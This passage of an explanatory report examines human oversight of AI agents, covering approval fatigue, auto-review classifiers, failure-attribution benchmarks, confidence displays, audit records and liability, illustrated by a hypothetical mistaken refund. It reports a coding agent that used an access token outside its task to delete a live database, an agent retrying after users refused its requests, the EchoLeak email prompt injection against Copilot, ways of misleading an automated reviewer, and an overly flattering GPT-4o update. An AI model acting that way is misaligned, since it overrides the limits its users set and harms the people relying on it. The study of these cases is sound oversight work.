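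*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done as part of ordinary work on software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from their earliest to their latest reviews. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. However, the agents may have improved, and the study didn't measure the code's quality directly.

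The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Most of that time was probably spent waiting for a reviewer, and a refund agent with a similar backlog would leave customers waiting overnight.

These results add to an older criticism of human oversight. Green (2021) compared 41 policies requiring people to oversee government algorithms with research on how people perform that task. He concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval. The shop could gather such evidence by planting some wrong refunds in the clerks' queue and counting how many they catch.

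Later evidence mostly supports Green's concern about performance, but it has gaps. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight consists of controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervising coding agents ran tests and inspected results but often missed the evidence that would have exposed a fault, so making them do more would not have fixed the problem. They were about as confident on tasks where people tended to miss the faults as on tasks where people tended to find them.

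### More approvals, fewer approvals or later review

Asking people to approve more actions can prevent harm that rules written in advance would miss. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, while others first set standing rules to allow, refuse or ask about types of action.

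The standing rules reduced requests from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted behaviour and did not reliably save time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133 when asked. Even when every action needed approval, roughly 40% of the unwanted ones went ahead. The study was too short to show what would happen after hundreds of requests.

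Frequent approval requests may lead people to stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request showed a command without making its effect clear. Refusing a request may not stop the agent. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach.

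An attacker can also exploit tired reviewers. In Turan's simulation, a malicious request sent after 50 harmless ones had a 40% chance of success when the system escalated most routine actions, and a zero chance when it escalated about a quarter of them.

Defenders of frequent approval can reply that companies should improve reviewers' working conditions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends deliberate pauses at important points, rotating reviewers, and training people to recognise fatigue. It argues that supervising automation weakens the skills that supervision requires, so reviewers also need practice at the underlying work. The paper draws on earlier research and doesn't test these measures together. At the shop, approving every refund would take at least 34 clerks, before allowing for rotation or breaks.

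The second approach is to use fewer approval points and place them better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) argues that review belongs where it can change the outcome, and that an approval point works only if a refusal stops the action. People also seem more willing to reject some requests than others. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, but 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of those rejections probably came from users changing their minds rather than spotting a danger, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically.

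OpenAI uses a second model to reduce how often Codex, its coding agent, stops to ask the user for approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative example from the company's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment, and the other 720 would previously have interrupted the user. The second model approved 713 of these and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions, so only three reached a person.

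However, nobody sees the errors that the filter misses. Anthropic's classifier has a fast first stage and a slower second stage that rechecks anything the first flags. The second stage cut the false alarm rate on ordinary actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of harmful actions missed rose from 6.6% to 17% in a test of 52 real cases. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead their reviewer.

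Random checks can reveal these misses. Suppose 5% of the decisions made under last year's policy were wrong. If a clerk checked ten random refunds an hour against the current policy, the chance of finding at least one error would be 40% in the first hour and 98% over an eight-hour shift. The checks would take the clerk 20 minutes an hour.

The third approach is to let the agent act, then review its work and reverse it if necessary. This avoids delay and suits people who prefer to watch an agent and step in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching becomes harder as the number of agents grows. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that oversight can become overloaded before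 people can intervene.

Reversal may also be incomplete. Restoring a file that an agent deleted doesn't recall an email it sent, and a refund can be reversed only if the customer pays it back. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that after software cancelled an agent's steps and removed them from its history, data from those steps sometimes remained in the model server's memory. The leftover data changed a later decision in 25 of 63 audited cases.

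The shop can avoid much of this by delaying the payment rather than the decision. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work that reduced irreversible mistakes by holding external actions in a temporary store for validation. If the shop held each payment until the next day, a clerk who found one wrong refund in a random check could use the lineage records to find every other decision that used the old policy. The shop could then suspend those payments. Customers would wait a day for their refunds, and the delay would help only if somebody checked before it ended.

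## Do records and scores help people find errors?

Before anyone can answer for a wrong refund, someone has to notice the error and find the step that caused it. In run 7F31, the accountant noticed the mistake after three weeks, and the engineer had to find the cause. A lineage record should help the engineer most, while a confidence score should help a clerk or an accountant choose which decisions to check.

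### Naming the step that caused the failure

Researchers call the engineer's task "failure attribution". *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure to the earliest step that contains a decisive error. A step contains a decisive error if the run would have succeeded had the action at that step been correct and the later steps followed correctly from it. In run 7F31, correcting either the search in step 2 or the decision in step 4 would have prevented the refund, so the failure is attributed to the search.

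Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead blame a later step if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. If the shop had told the decision step (step 4) to check the policy's dates, they would blame that step. The difference could matter in a dispute, because a contractor maintains the search but the shop wrote the instructions for the decision.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. The labelling took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the experts were unsure about 15–30% of their labels before discussing them.

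The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. When it read a whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time on average. The best method for finding the exact step was to read one step at a time until the model detected a mistake, but this succeeded only 14.2% of the time. In the shorter runs, which had at most ten steps, a random guess would have found the step 19% of the time, more often than reading the whole log did. In the longest runs, of 93 to 130 steps, every method scored close to zero.

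The results were more useful when combined across many failures. In one system's failures, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent most often at fault. A shop with thousands of failed refunds could use such a count to decide what to repair first, but not to tell a customer what happened to one claim.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder task, in which a model has to give the location and type of each of 841 errors in 148 traces recorded with OpenTelemetry. A person needed 30–40 minutes to label a trace. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on traces of research questions and 5% on traces of software repairs. Some traces were too long for several of the models to read.

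### Newer results

Scores have risen a lot since then, mainly because researchers stopped asking a model to read everything and name the faulty step in one answer. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first has a model work out which earlier steps each step took information from. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces their effects forward and their sources backward, and picks the step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

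In one of their examples, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. It retrieved the right table at step 12, overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* when comparing the rankings at step 16, and gave a total of five instead of six at step 19. Because the table was correct, a reviewer could find the mistake at step 16 only by comparing the table with the final total.

| Test | Source of the errors | One model, one prompt | Best newer method |
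|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When: exact step | The agents' own | 15–18% | 52.7% |
| TRAIL, research questions: location and type | The agents' own | 14.6% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL, software repairs: location and type | The agents' own | 1.4% | 63.8% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 runs: exact step | Planted | 68–72% | 80.3% |

In the first and last rows, Deng and colleagues used the same three models for both approaches, so the gain came from the method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found that larger models weren't consistently better at finding the step when simply asked to find it.

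The TRAIL results come from Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*. They work at Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software. Their system evaluates each step separately, then checks the whole run for problems such as repeated tool calls. Their score is the share of reported errors that match a labelled one. It doesn't count missed errors, so a system that reported only a few obvious errors could score well.

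The last row of the table shows much higher scores, even for a single prompt. Who&When Pro avoids the work of labelling by planting errors. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's builders inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run if it then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with known causes.

Planted errors may be much easier to find than natural ones. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to rank the steps of a run by their wording. It found the exact step in 90.9% of the planted failures but only 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark. Part of the difference may come from training data, since the researchers had 6,257 planted failures and only 218 natural ones.

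Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found another likely reason. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier that read the reasoning at each step in isolation picked the planted error 95–100% of the time. It couldn't compare steps, so it must have recognised something in the text of the planted ones. In one of the two systems, the agent's written reasoning also stopped at the planted error in 310 of 311 runs, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was almost always right.

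Xu and Gao then trained models on that system's labels. These models scored nearly 100%, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. RecordRoute also scores each step by its words, so its 90.9% may partly reflect the same clues.

The refund agent's mistake left no clues of this kind. Only the end date distinguished last year's policy from a current one, and the agent applied it sensibly. The 52.7% on Who&When is therefore a better guide to what the shop could expect than the 90.9%, although a refund has only five steps to search.

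### What the record has to contain

The content of a record affects how often a reader can find the cause of a failure. Chen and colleagues collected 220 natural failures from three agent systems and recorded each step's inputs and outputs, along with how each system was set up. Given only the outputs, their software found the right step 17% of the time and the right agent 54% of the time. The full record raised these rates to 30% and 66%. When the software could also rerun the system to test possible causes, it found the right step 33% of the time.

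Removing the inputs from the full record lowered the step score the most, to 19%, while removing the description of the system lowered it to 23%. Chen and colleagues also examined the Who&When logs, which mostly contain outputs, and judged that in at least 21% of the cases developers couldn't reliably find the cause. Even a perfect method might therefore disagree with some of that benchmark's labels.

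*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested the same idea on artificial traces with a fault much like the shop's. An agent has to update one record, such as an order. One component picks a valid reference to the wrong record, every later step handles that reference correctly, and the update succeeds on the wrong record. A final check then reports the mismatch. Zhu and Pu gave five leading models 216 faulty traces and 96 sound ones, with different fields hidden.

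When the traces had only metadata, such as each event's type, status and tool, the models identified almost perfectly whether a run had failed, but they found the step where the fault began at most 0.5% of the time. With the full trace, they found it between 33.8% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the model. Hiding just the reference that each component had chosen reduced every model's score to zero. This follows partly from the design, because the traces came in pairs that differed only in where the wrong reference entered. Without that field, the two traces in a pair were identical, so no reader could have told their causes apart.

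When a record doesn't show the cause of an error, the ideal answer states that. Zhu and Pu instructed the models to check that they had enough evidence before naming a step as the cause. Three of the models then gave fewer unsupported answers, but the other two still named a cause every time. An engineer who uses a model to read traces may therefore get a confident answer that the record doesn't support.

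Metadata would have helped the shop even less than these results suggest. The models could detect failures because the final check had marked them. But in run 7F31, every step ended normally and the payment service accepted the payment, so a log of statuses would have looked like one from a correct refund.

### People reading records

In all these tests, software read the records. People supplied the correct answers, and even with the records in front of them, they found the work slow and sometimes disagreed. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts had the inputs, the outputs and the system's design, so more detailed logging probably wouldn't have removed all the disagreement.

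The benchmarks don't measure how much a record helps, because nobody timed the experts working without one. The Agent Flight Recorder study tested only its authors' own searches. People may also overlook the evidence they have, as they often did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

The case for records is therefore strongest where a search is impossible without them, as with the 8,000 claims decided under the old policy. These benchmarks don't show whether the record would also help the engineer find the first error faster, or by how much.

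### What happens when people see a score

A score could help earlier, by showing a clerk which refunds to check more closely. Researchers have to measure trust, time and correctness separately to find out whether it does, because a display can change one without changing the others.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, 27 people solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each with a missing panel. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8% but hardly changed their confidence, which went from 3.66 to 3.61 on a scale of 1 to 5. The explanation then made them more confident (3.81) but not more accurate (48.8%).

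The second experiment compared displays. Five groups, totaling 100 people, each worked on hard puzzles, ten per person, selected so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People without the AI got 24.6% right, while the groups that saw its answers got between 53.5% and 60.5%. The group that also saw the AI's probability for each option did best, but the differences between the groups that saw the AI's answers could be due to chance. That group rated its display as significantly clearer than the groups with explanations rated theirs. It also gave the highest trust ratings, but not significantly so.

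The third experiment had a different result. Another 80 people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which ask readers to assess a written argument. The AI was again right 60% of the time. This table shows how often people followed it when it was right, and how often they replaced its wrong answers with right ones:

| Task and display | Followed a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Correct overall |
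|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Puzzles, with the AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| LSAT, answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT, with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| LSAT, with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT, with the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

On the LSAT, people who saw the AI's explanations scored 24 percentage points higher than people who saw only its answers, and they also did better than the AI alone. Probabilities didn't help. One plausible reason is that a reader can check an explanation of a written argument against the argument itself. A description of a visual pattern may be harder to check, and a probability gives the reader nothing to check. Each group had only 20 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the difference is too large to dismiss.

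### Effects on trust and time

In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) studied 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, who classified ultrasound images of breast tissue as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians classified ten images at each stage, first alone, then with the AI's suggestion, then with its probabilities as well, and finally with two versions that also marked the suspected tumour. The AI was correct about 81% of the time.

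When the AI's highest probability was below 90%, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to diagnose than when they saw no score. All three effects were statistically significant, though trust fell by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale. Designers would want roughly this reaction to a doubtful suggestion.

The effects of high confidence scores are less clear. The paper's abstract reports that high scores substantially increased trust, but its results show a small rise that could be chance (p = 0.169). It also reports that high scores made diagnoses less accurate because clinicians relied on them too much. The measured drop of 1.5 percentage points was statistically significant, while a drop of 8.7 points with low scores was not. It would be odd for only the much smaller drop to be significant, so the figures may contain an error.

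The design also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the scores. Each image came with its own score rather than a randomly assigned one, and an image that confuses the AI may well be difficult for a radiologist too. Clinicians might have slowed down on those images without seeing any score. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, so practice and tiredness could have affected the results.

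A displayed score can also change how sure people are of themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from eight facts, such as age and occupation, whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant made 40 predictions alone, then 40 with an AI that showed its confidence, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was also about 80%, so its scores were close to calibrated.

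People's average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it and stayed closer to it afterwards. The accuracy of their own predictions didn't change. Before they saw the AI, more confident people tended to be slightly more accurate, but this link disappeared while they worked with it and didn't return afterwards. Most participants were already overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its level made them worse at judging their own accuracy. Telling people after each prediction whether they had been right reduced the shift in confidence.

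Every group saw the AI's scores, so some of the change might have happened with practice alone. If the effect is real, a clerk who spends the day looking at scores of 0.95 could become surer of each approval without getting better at spotting wrong refunds. The shop would then learn less from asking clerks how sure they are. Regular feedback on planted errors might help.

### What the person has to know

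A score can lead people to trust an AI in the right places and still not improve their decisions. Suppose a clerk takes over every decision with a low score. The share of correct decisions then changes by

q × (h − a),

where q is the share of decisions with a low score, a is the agent's accuracy on those decisions, and h is the clerk's accuracy on the same ones. The result is positive only if the clerk is right more often than the agent in exactly the cases where the agent is unsure.

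Say that 100 of the shop's 1,000 refunds an hour have low scores and the agent is right on 60 of those. A clerk who reads only the policy and the courier's reply that the agent read may be right on only 55, and the shop then makes five more mistakes an hour than if it had left the decisions to the agent. With the same scores and the same calibration, a clerk who can also phone the courier and ask who signed for the parcel may be right on 80, and the shop then makes 20 fewer mistakes an hour than the agent would alone.

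This fits the results of the puzzle experiment. People who saw probabilities corrected 37.5% of the AI's wrong answers, which added 15 percentage points to its accuracy of 60%. But they also rejected about a quarter of its right answers, which lowered accuracy by 14.5 points. They knew too little about the puzzles to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far enough apart, and kept the person's answer otherwise. They calculated this afterwards from the same group's answers, so it needs a fresh test, but it suggests that a score may be more useful for deciding whether the AI or a person makes the decision than for showing to a clerk.

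In run 7F31, a clerk who knew the current policy knew something the agent didn't, but the score wouldn't have directed the clerk to it. Showing the policy passage and its end date, which were already in the lineage record, would have been more useful than showing the score because, like the explanations on the LSAT, they would have given the clerk something to check.

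## Do records of AI systems make anyone answerable?

Finding the outdated policy doesn't oblige the shop to do anything about it. The customer in run 7F31 may have nowhere to object, and the manager who waived checks on refunds under €100 may never have to explain that choice. Records can help with both problems, but only if somebody uses them to demand an answer.

Strong evidence that records help make people answerable would come from comparing organisations that keep them with similar ones that don't, or one organisation before and after it started. Researchers could count corrected errors, successful complaints or sanctions, or test whether the people and companies on record behave better. Sanctions are hard to interpret. Fines may rise after a recording rule takes effect because the records exposed more wrongdoing or because the regulator hired more staff, and they may fall because companies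 are behaving better or hiding more.

Corrected errors are a better measure, provided that someone counts all the errors. Suppose a shop keeps no records for a month, wrongly refuses 100 refunds, learns of 12 of these errors and corrects 10. The next month it keeps records and again wrongly refuses 100, but learns of 60 and corrects 30. Three times as many customers get their money, but the share of known errors that the shop corrects falls from 83% to 50%. To avoid being misled, the shop's accountant would have to check a random sample of refusals from both months by the same method.

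Two recent studies are relevant, though neither makes a comparison of this kind. One covers what staff said record-keeping had changed, and the other covers what can be learned about agents from public documents.

### A survey of people who work with records

Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They asked 400 working professionals with software development experience whether they had worked with algorithmic systems, then invited those who said yes until 100 had answered. The respondents came from 21 countries, and most had no more than five years' experience. Their organisations used the systems for jobs such as hiring, purchasing and logistics, so the results aren't specifically about agents.

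| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| The organisation records information about its system automatically | 87% |
| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees resisted or tried to evade the record-keeping | 23% |
| Outsiders questioned or challenged the organisation's records | 11% |

Of the 58 people who reported a change in their organisation, 50 thought it was for the better. They mentioned better compliance and efficiency, for example, and some said colleagues had become more careful.

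The last row comes closest to accountability in Bovens' sense, which requires a forum that can ask questions. The 11% includes questions from clients as well as regulators, and the survey doesn't show how many led to a correction or a penalty. The figure could be low because outsiders rarely look, because they look and find nothing to question, or because the legal department handles their questions and the developers never hear of them.

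The reasons respondents gave for keeping records suggest that the records are mainly for internal use. Respondents could choose several reasons, and 74% said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance. Monitoring or improving staff performance was chosen by 47%, and compliance with laws and regulations by 31%.

If nobody outside the team reads a record, serious gaps can go unnoticed. Azarang describes an organisation that approved the release of an AI system based on 14 records. In all of them, the field for identifying what had been tested was blank. The organisation's own checks missed this, but a separate tool that read the published records found it, and the team fixed it within a week.

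Outsiders can't always make such a check. Azarang also examined 15 public software projects that used tools to attest how their software was built. Seven released only source code, so there was no finished file to compare with the attestation. Azarang could check seven of the other eight, and five of those had linked their evidence to the released files as promised.

### How record-keeping changes the work

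Chappidi and colleagues use the term *accountability capture* for the way organisations rearrange their work to produce the records that accountability requires, and for the effects that follow. They adapt the idea from Philip Agre, who described in 1993 how companies reorganised work so that computers could track it. Agre's account has five phases, which might look like this if the shop began recording how its clerks review refunds:

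1. **Analysis:** the shop divides a review into parts it can record, such as opening the case, reading the policy and deciding.
2. **Articulation:** it arranges these parts into a standard sequence and writes a list of permitted reasons for refusing a refund.
3. **Imposition:** it requires every clerk to follow the sequence and choose a reason from the list.
4. **Instrumentation:** software records each step, and the clerks start to adjust their work to the software.
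5. **Elaboration:** managers analyse the records, set targets and revise the list.

A clerk with a target of 30 cases an hour may learn to open the policy for one second so that the record shows the clerk consulted it. If the real reason for a refusal isn't on the list, the clerk will choose another that is. The regulator would get a complete record even though the clerk had hardly reviewed the cases.

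One survey respondent reported that people had made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit. A hash chain would expose those changes, but not a misleading reason a clerk entered at the start. Others said colleagues had become depressed or less active at work, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Some resistance may therefore be a reaction to surveillance rather than an attempt to hide mistakes. In 16% of cases, respondents said their organisation had to record information it would prefer not to.

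The survey is good evidence that these effects occur, but not of how common they are. Even if the 100 people had been a random sample, the 11% would be compatible with a true figure of about 6% to 19%. But they were paid volunteers who described their own experience, and nobody checked their answers against their employers' records. Azarang points out, in another context, that auditors treat asking people as weak evidence that needs support from inspection.

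Someone responsible for a record-keeping system has a reason to think well of it, which could inflate the number of positive changes reported. Colleagues won't notice employees who evade the system successfully, so 23% could be too low. Without a comparison group, respondents had to judge for themselves whether the records or something else, such as new management, had caused the changes.

### From permission to complaint

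Shi and DiFranzo took a different approach and examined what a member of the public can find out about agents. They collected 63 documents, of which 46 were research papers and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. For each document, they graded how clearly it described certain functions:

| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
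| Traces or monitoring | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Way to contest an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three rows add up to 62 because the function didn't apply to one document.)

The criteria for "clear" were strict. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery, because a second attempt doesn't undo the effects of the first. A feedback form didn't count as a way to contest an action unless the document described how someone would review the complaint. Only one document met this standard, and it presented a general approach to designing AI that people can contest rather than a working agent.

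These figures show what the documents describe, not how many companies have the controls. A company may handle disputes under its terms of service, which a paper about its agent wouldn't cover. A researcher presenting a new benchmark has no particular reason to discuss complaints. The 17 documents that weren't classed as research papers showed the same pattern, though 17 is a small number. Nine clearly described traces, and one clearly described a way to contest decisions.

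The selection also favoured traces, because a document had to describe at least one mechanism through which the agent acted, in enough detail to grade at least two functions. Documents about tools and their outputs were more likely to meet this requirement than documents about complaints. One person did most of the grading, and no second person graded the documents independently, which matters most for the large "partial" column. A few disputed grades could not reverse the gap between 37 and 1, but the gap mainly reflects what authors choose to write about.

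Shi and DiFranzo's more useful contribution is a path with seven stages, which they follow for one action at a time. A company may have every control on a checklist and still fail if the controls don't connect. For example, it might require approval for deleting a file but not for sending a message. Here is the path for the mistaken refund:

| Stage | What it requires | Run 7F31 |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Someone authorised this action, within a known scope | Refunds up to €100, but the approval was for an older version of the prompt |
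| Action | The step that changed something is identifiable | €48 paid at 14:02:10 |
| Trace | Evidence connects the request to the effect | Yes, including the outdated policy |
| Checkpoint | Someone or something can stop the action in time | None, because of the waiver |
| Validation | A checker uses evidence that differs from the agent's | The accountant, three weeks later |
| Recovery | Someone can undo the effect or compensate for it | Only if the customer pays the money back |
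| Contestation | An affected person can obtain a review and a remedy | Nothing on record |

The 20 parallel answers behind the confidence score don't count as validation, because they came from the same model and relied on the same policy.

The customer's main problem is in the last row. The customer has no access to the shop's record and doesn't know the run's number. The shop could fix this with little effort. Its request for the money could include a reference number, the policy it now relies on, the name of the office that reviews objections and a deadline for replying. The customer could then challenge the decision without seeing the whole record.

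Other people may need a similar route. If the customer insists that the signature is false, suspicion falls on the courier's driver, who never used the agent and may not know that the shop has one. Shi and DiFranzo found that 30 of the 63 documents clearly involved effects on third parties, but that these documents rarely described how an affected person would learn of the action or challenge it.

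### Can logging take the place of accountability?

Shi and DiFranzo argue that if a company provides only a trace, users and other affected people have to check the agent's work, often after the action can no longer be reversed. The company keeps the savings from automation, while these people have to find and prove the error. A more detailed trace can seem like progress even if nobody gains the power to stop or correct anything.

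The audit is consistent with this argument but doesn't establish it. Documents could describe traces and omit remedies even if the traces hadn't discouraged anyone from providing remedies. Stronger evidence would be, for example, companies closing complaint routes after introducing detailed logs, or regulators accepting logs in place of complaint routes.

The opposing concern is that without logs there may be nothing to base an answer on. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) says that when an agent causes harm, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and its changes, and details of the tools the agent used. With these, they can look for causes in how developers built the system, the circumstances of the task, and how the agent handled information. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that activity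 logs help investigators connect an agent's behaviour to particular users' choices.

As an example of the problem, Ezell and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a security flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Researchers found that an attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

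From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's filters had stopped neither the malicious email nor the leak. They couldn't tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The difference could affect the repair, because clearer labelling of emails might help in the first case but not in the second. To investigate further, they would need the email, the prompts, the model's reasoning and the details of Microsoft's fix. (The reasoning might not settle the matter, since models often leave out what influenced them.)

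Some investigation is possible without logs, but Ezell and colleagues say that a fuller one "may not be possible" when a company stores no data. In the EchoLeak case, it was clear without logs that Microsoft had to repair its own product, but outsiders needed them to judge whether the repair was good enough.

Even full access to a model and its training records doesn't guarantee an explanation of its behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company had both the model and the records, but it could say only that several changes "may have played a part" in combination.

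Logs can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept its business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, longer if it detected a breach of its rules, and some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. The accountant found the wrong refund after 21 days. If the shop's supplier had the same 30-day policy, an investigator would have had nine days left to request the supplier's copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs longer for agents that can make purchases or financial decisions, and extending storage whenever an incident needs further investigation.

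Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a log held by a developer doesn't make the developer answerable, because outsiders can't analyse it and the developer has little incentive to share the findings. Public databases of AI incidents lack these logs because they rely mostly on news reports and voluntary submissions. Governments can require companies to hand over evidence, but the public may never learn what an investigation found if it stays confidential. Uncertainty about liability also discourages companies from documenting incidents, since a thorough record could be used against them.

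A company could satisfy both sides by keeping the evidence and giving an outsider the right to use it. Neither the survey nor the audit tested whether this leads to more corrections or successful complaints.

### Two cases

In late April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and that it was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with a login credential. It found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used the token to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

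Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the agent deleted the database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. In *Cruce de cables*, a Spanish account of what appears to be the same incident, Wicho (2026) says the data loss was temporary.

This sequence of events shows how the deletion happened, but not who should answer for it. PocketOS could argue that a coding agent should never use a credential it wasn't given for the task. The maker of Cursor could reply that PocketOS shouldn't have left such a powerful token within the agent's reach. Either could ask why the cloud provider let one token delete a live database without further confirmation. Even the companies' roles can be confused. Mallett wrote that Anthropic operates Cursor, but Anthropic only supplied the model.

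A trace could show which token the agent used and when. A lineage record could also show who issued the token, for what purpose and with what limits, which would be more useful in dividing the blame. But a contract, a law or a court would still have to determine who had a duty to prevent the deletion. The agent's apology does not settle this, because it is text generated by a model and does not commit any company to a remedy.

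Brinsa also reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. Ferguson's position is not a court ruling. Brinsa, a commentator, predicts that responsibility will fall on the people who wrote an agent's instructions, gave it authority and controlled the evidence.

On 9 June 2026, the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the sources they cited made the connection (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*). The case concerned published text rather than an agent's actions.

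Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and that they can check the sources themselves. The court rejected this defence and treated the AI summaries as Google's own statements, calling them "above all an expression of Google's business activities" (quoted in Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026).

The links to sources were a simple public record of where the summaries supposedly came from. They helped expose the false statements, because anyone could see that the sources didn't support what the summaries said. Google also tried to use the links to make users responsible for checking the summaries, which is the shift that Shi and DiFranzo warn about. The court's reasoning depended on whose statements the summaries were, so it could hold Google liable without establishing why the model had produced them.

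The ruling doesn't settle who pays when an agent takes a harmful action, especially if several companies were involved. Eight days later, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) described liability to consumers as still wide open.

If courts treated an agent's payments as they did Google's summaries, a customer could hold the shop responsible without seeing any trace. The shop would need its records to recover its losses from the contractor that maintains the search index. If 5% of the 8,000 decisions under the old policy were mistaken refunds of €48 each, the claim would be for €19,200. The shop would have to show that each refund relied on the outdated file and that the contractor was responsible for keeping the index current.

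## What happened where recording was already compulsory?

Nobody has yet compared companies that keep lineage records of their agents with similar companies that don't, and surveys of staff are a weak substitute. The EU's logging duties for high-risk AI don't start until December 2027. But stock exchanges, carmakers, police forces and hospitals have recorded their work for years, often because a law or an employer required it. Some of the costs are public, researchers have run a few controlled trials, and courts have tested several of the records.

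### Stock trading

A stock order is in some ways like a refund run. Software places most orders, people rarely check them one by one, and each order may pass through several companies before it has any effect.

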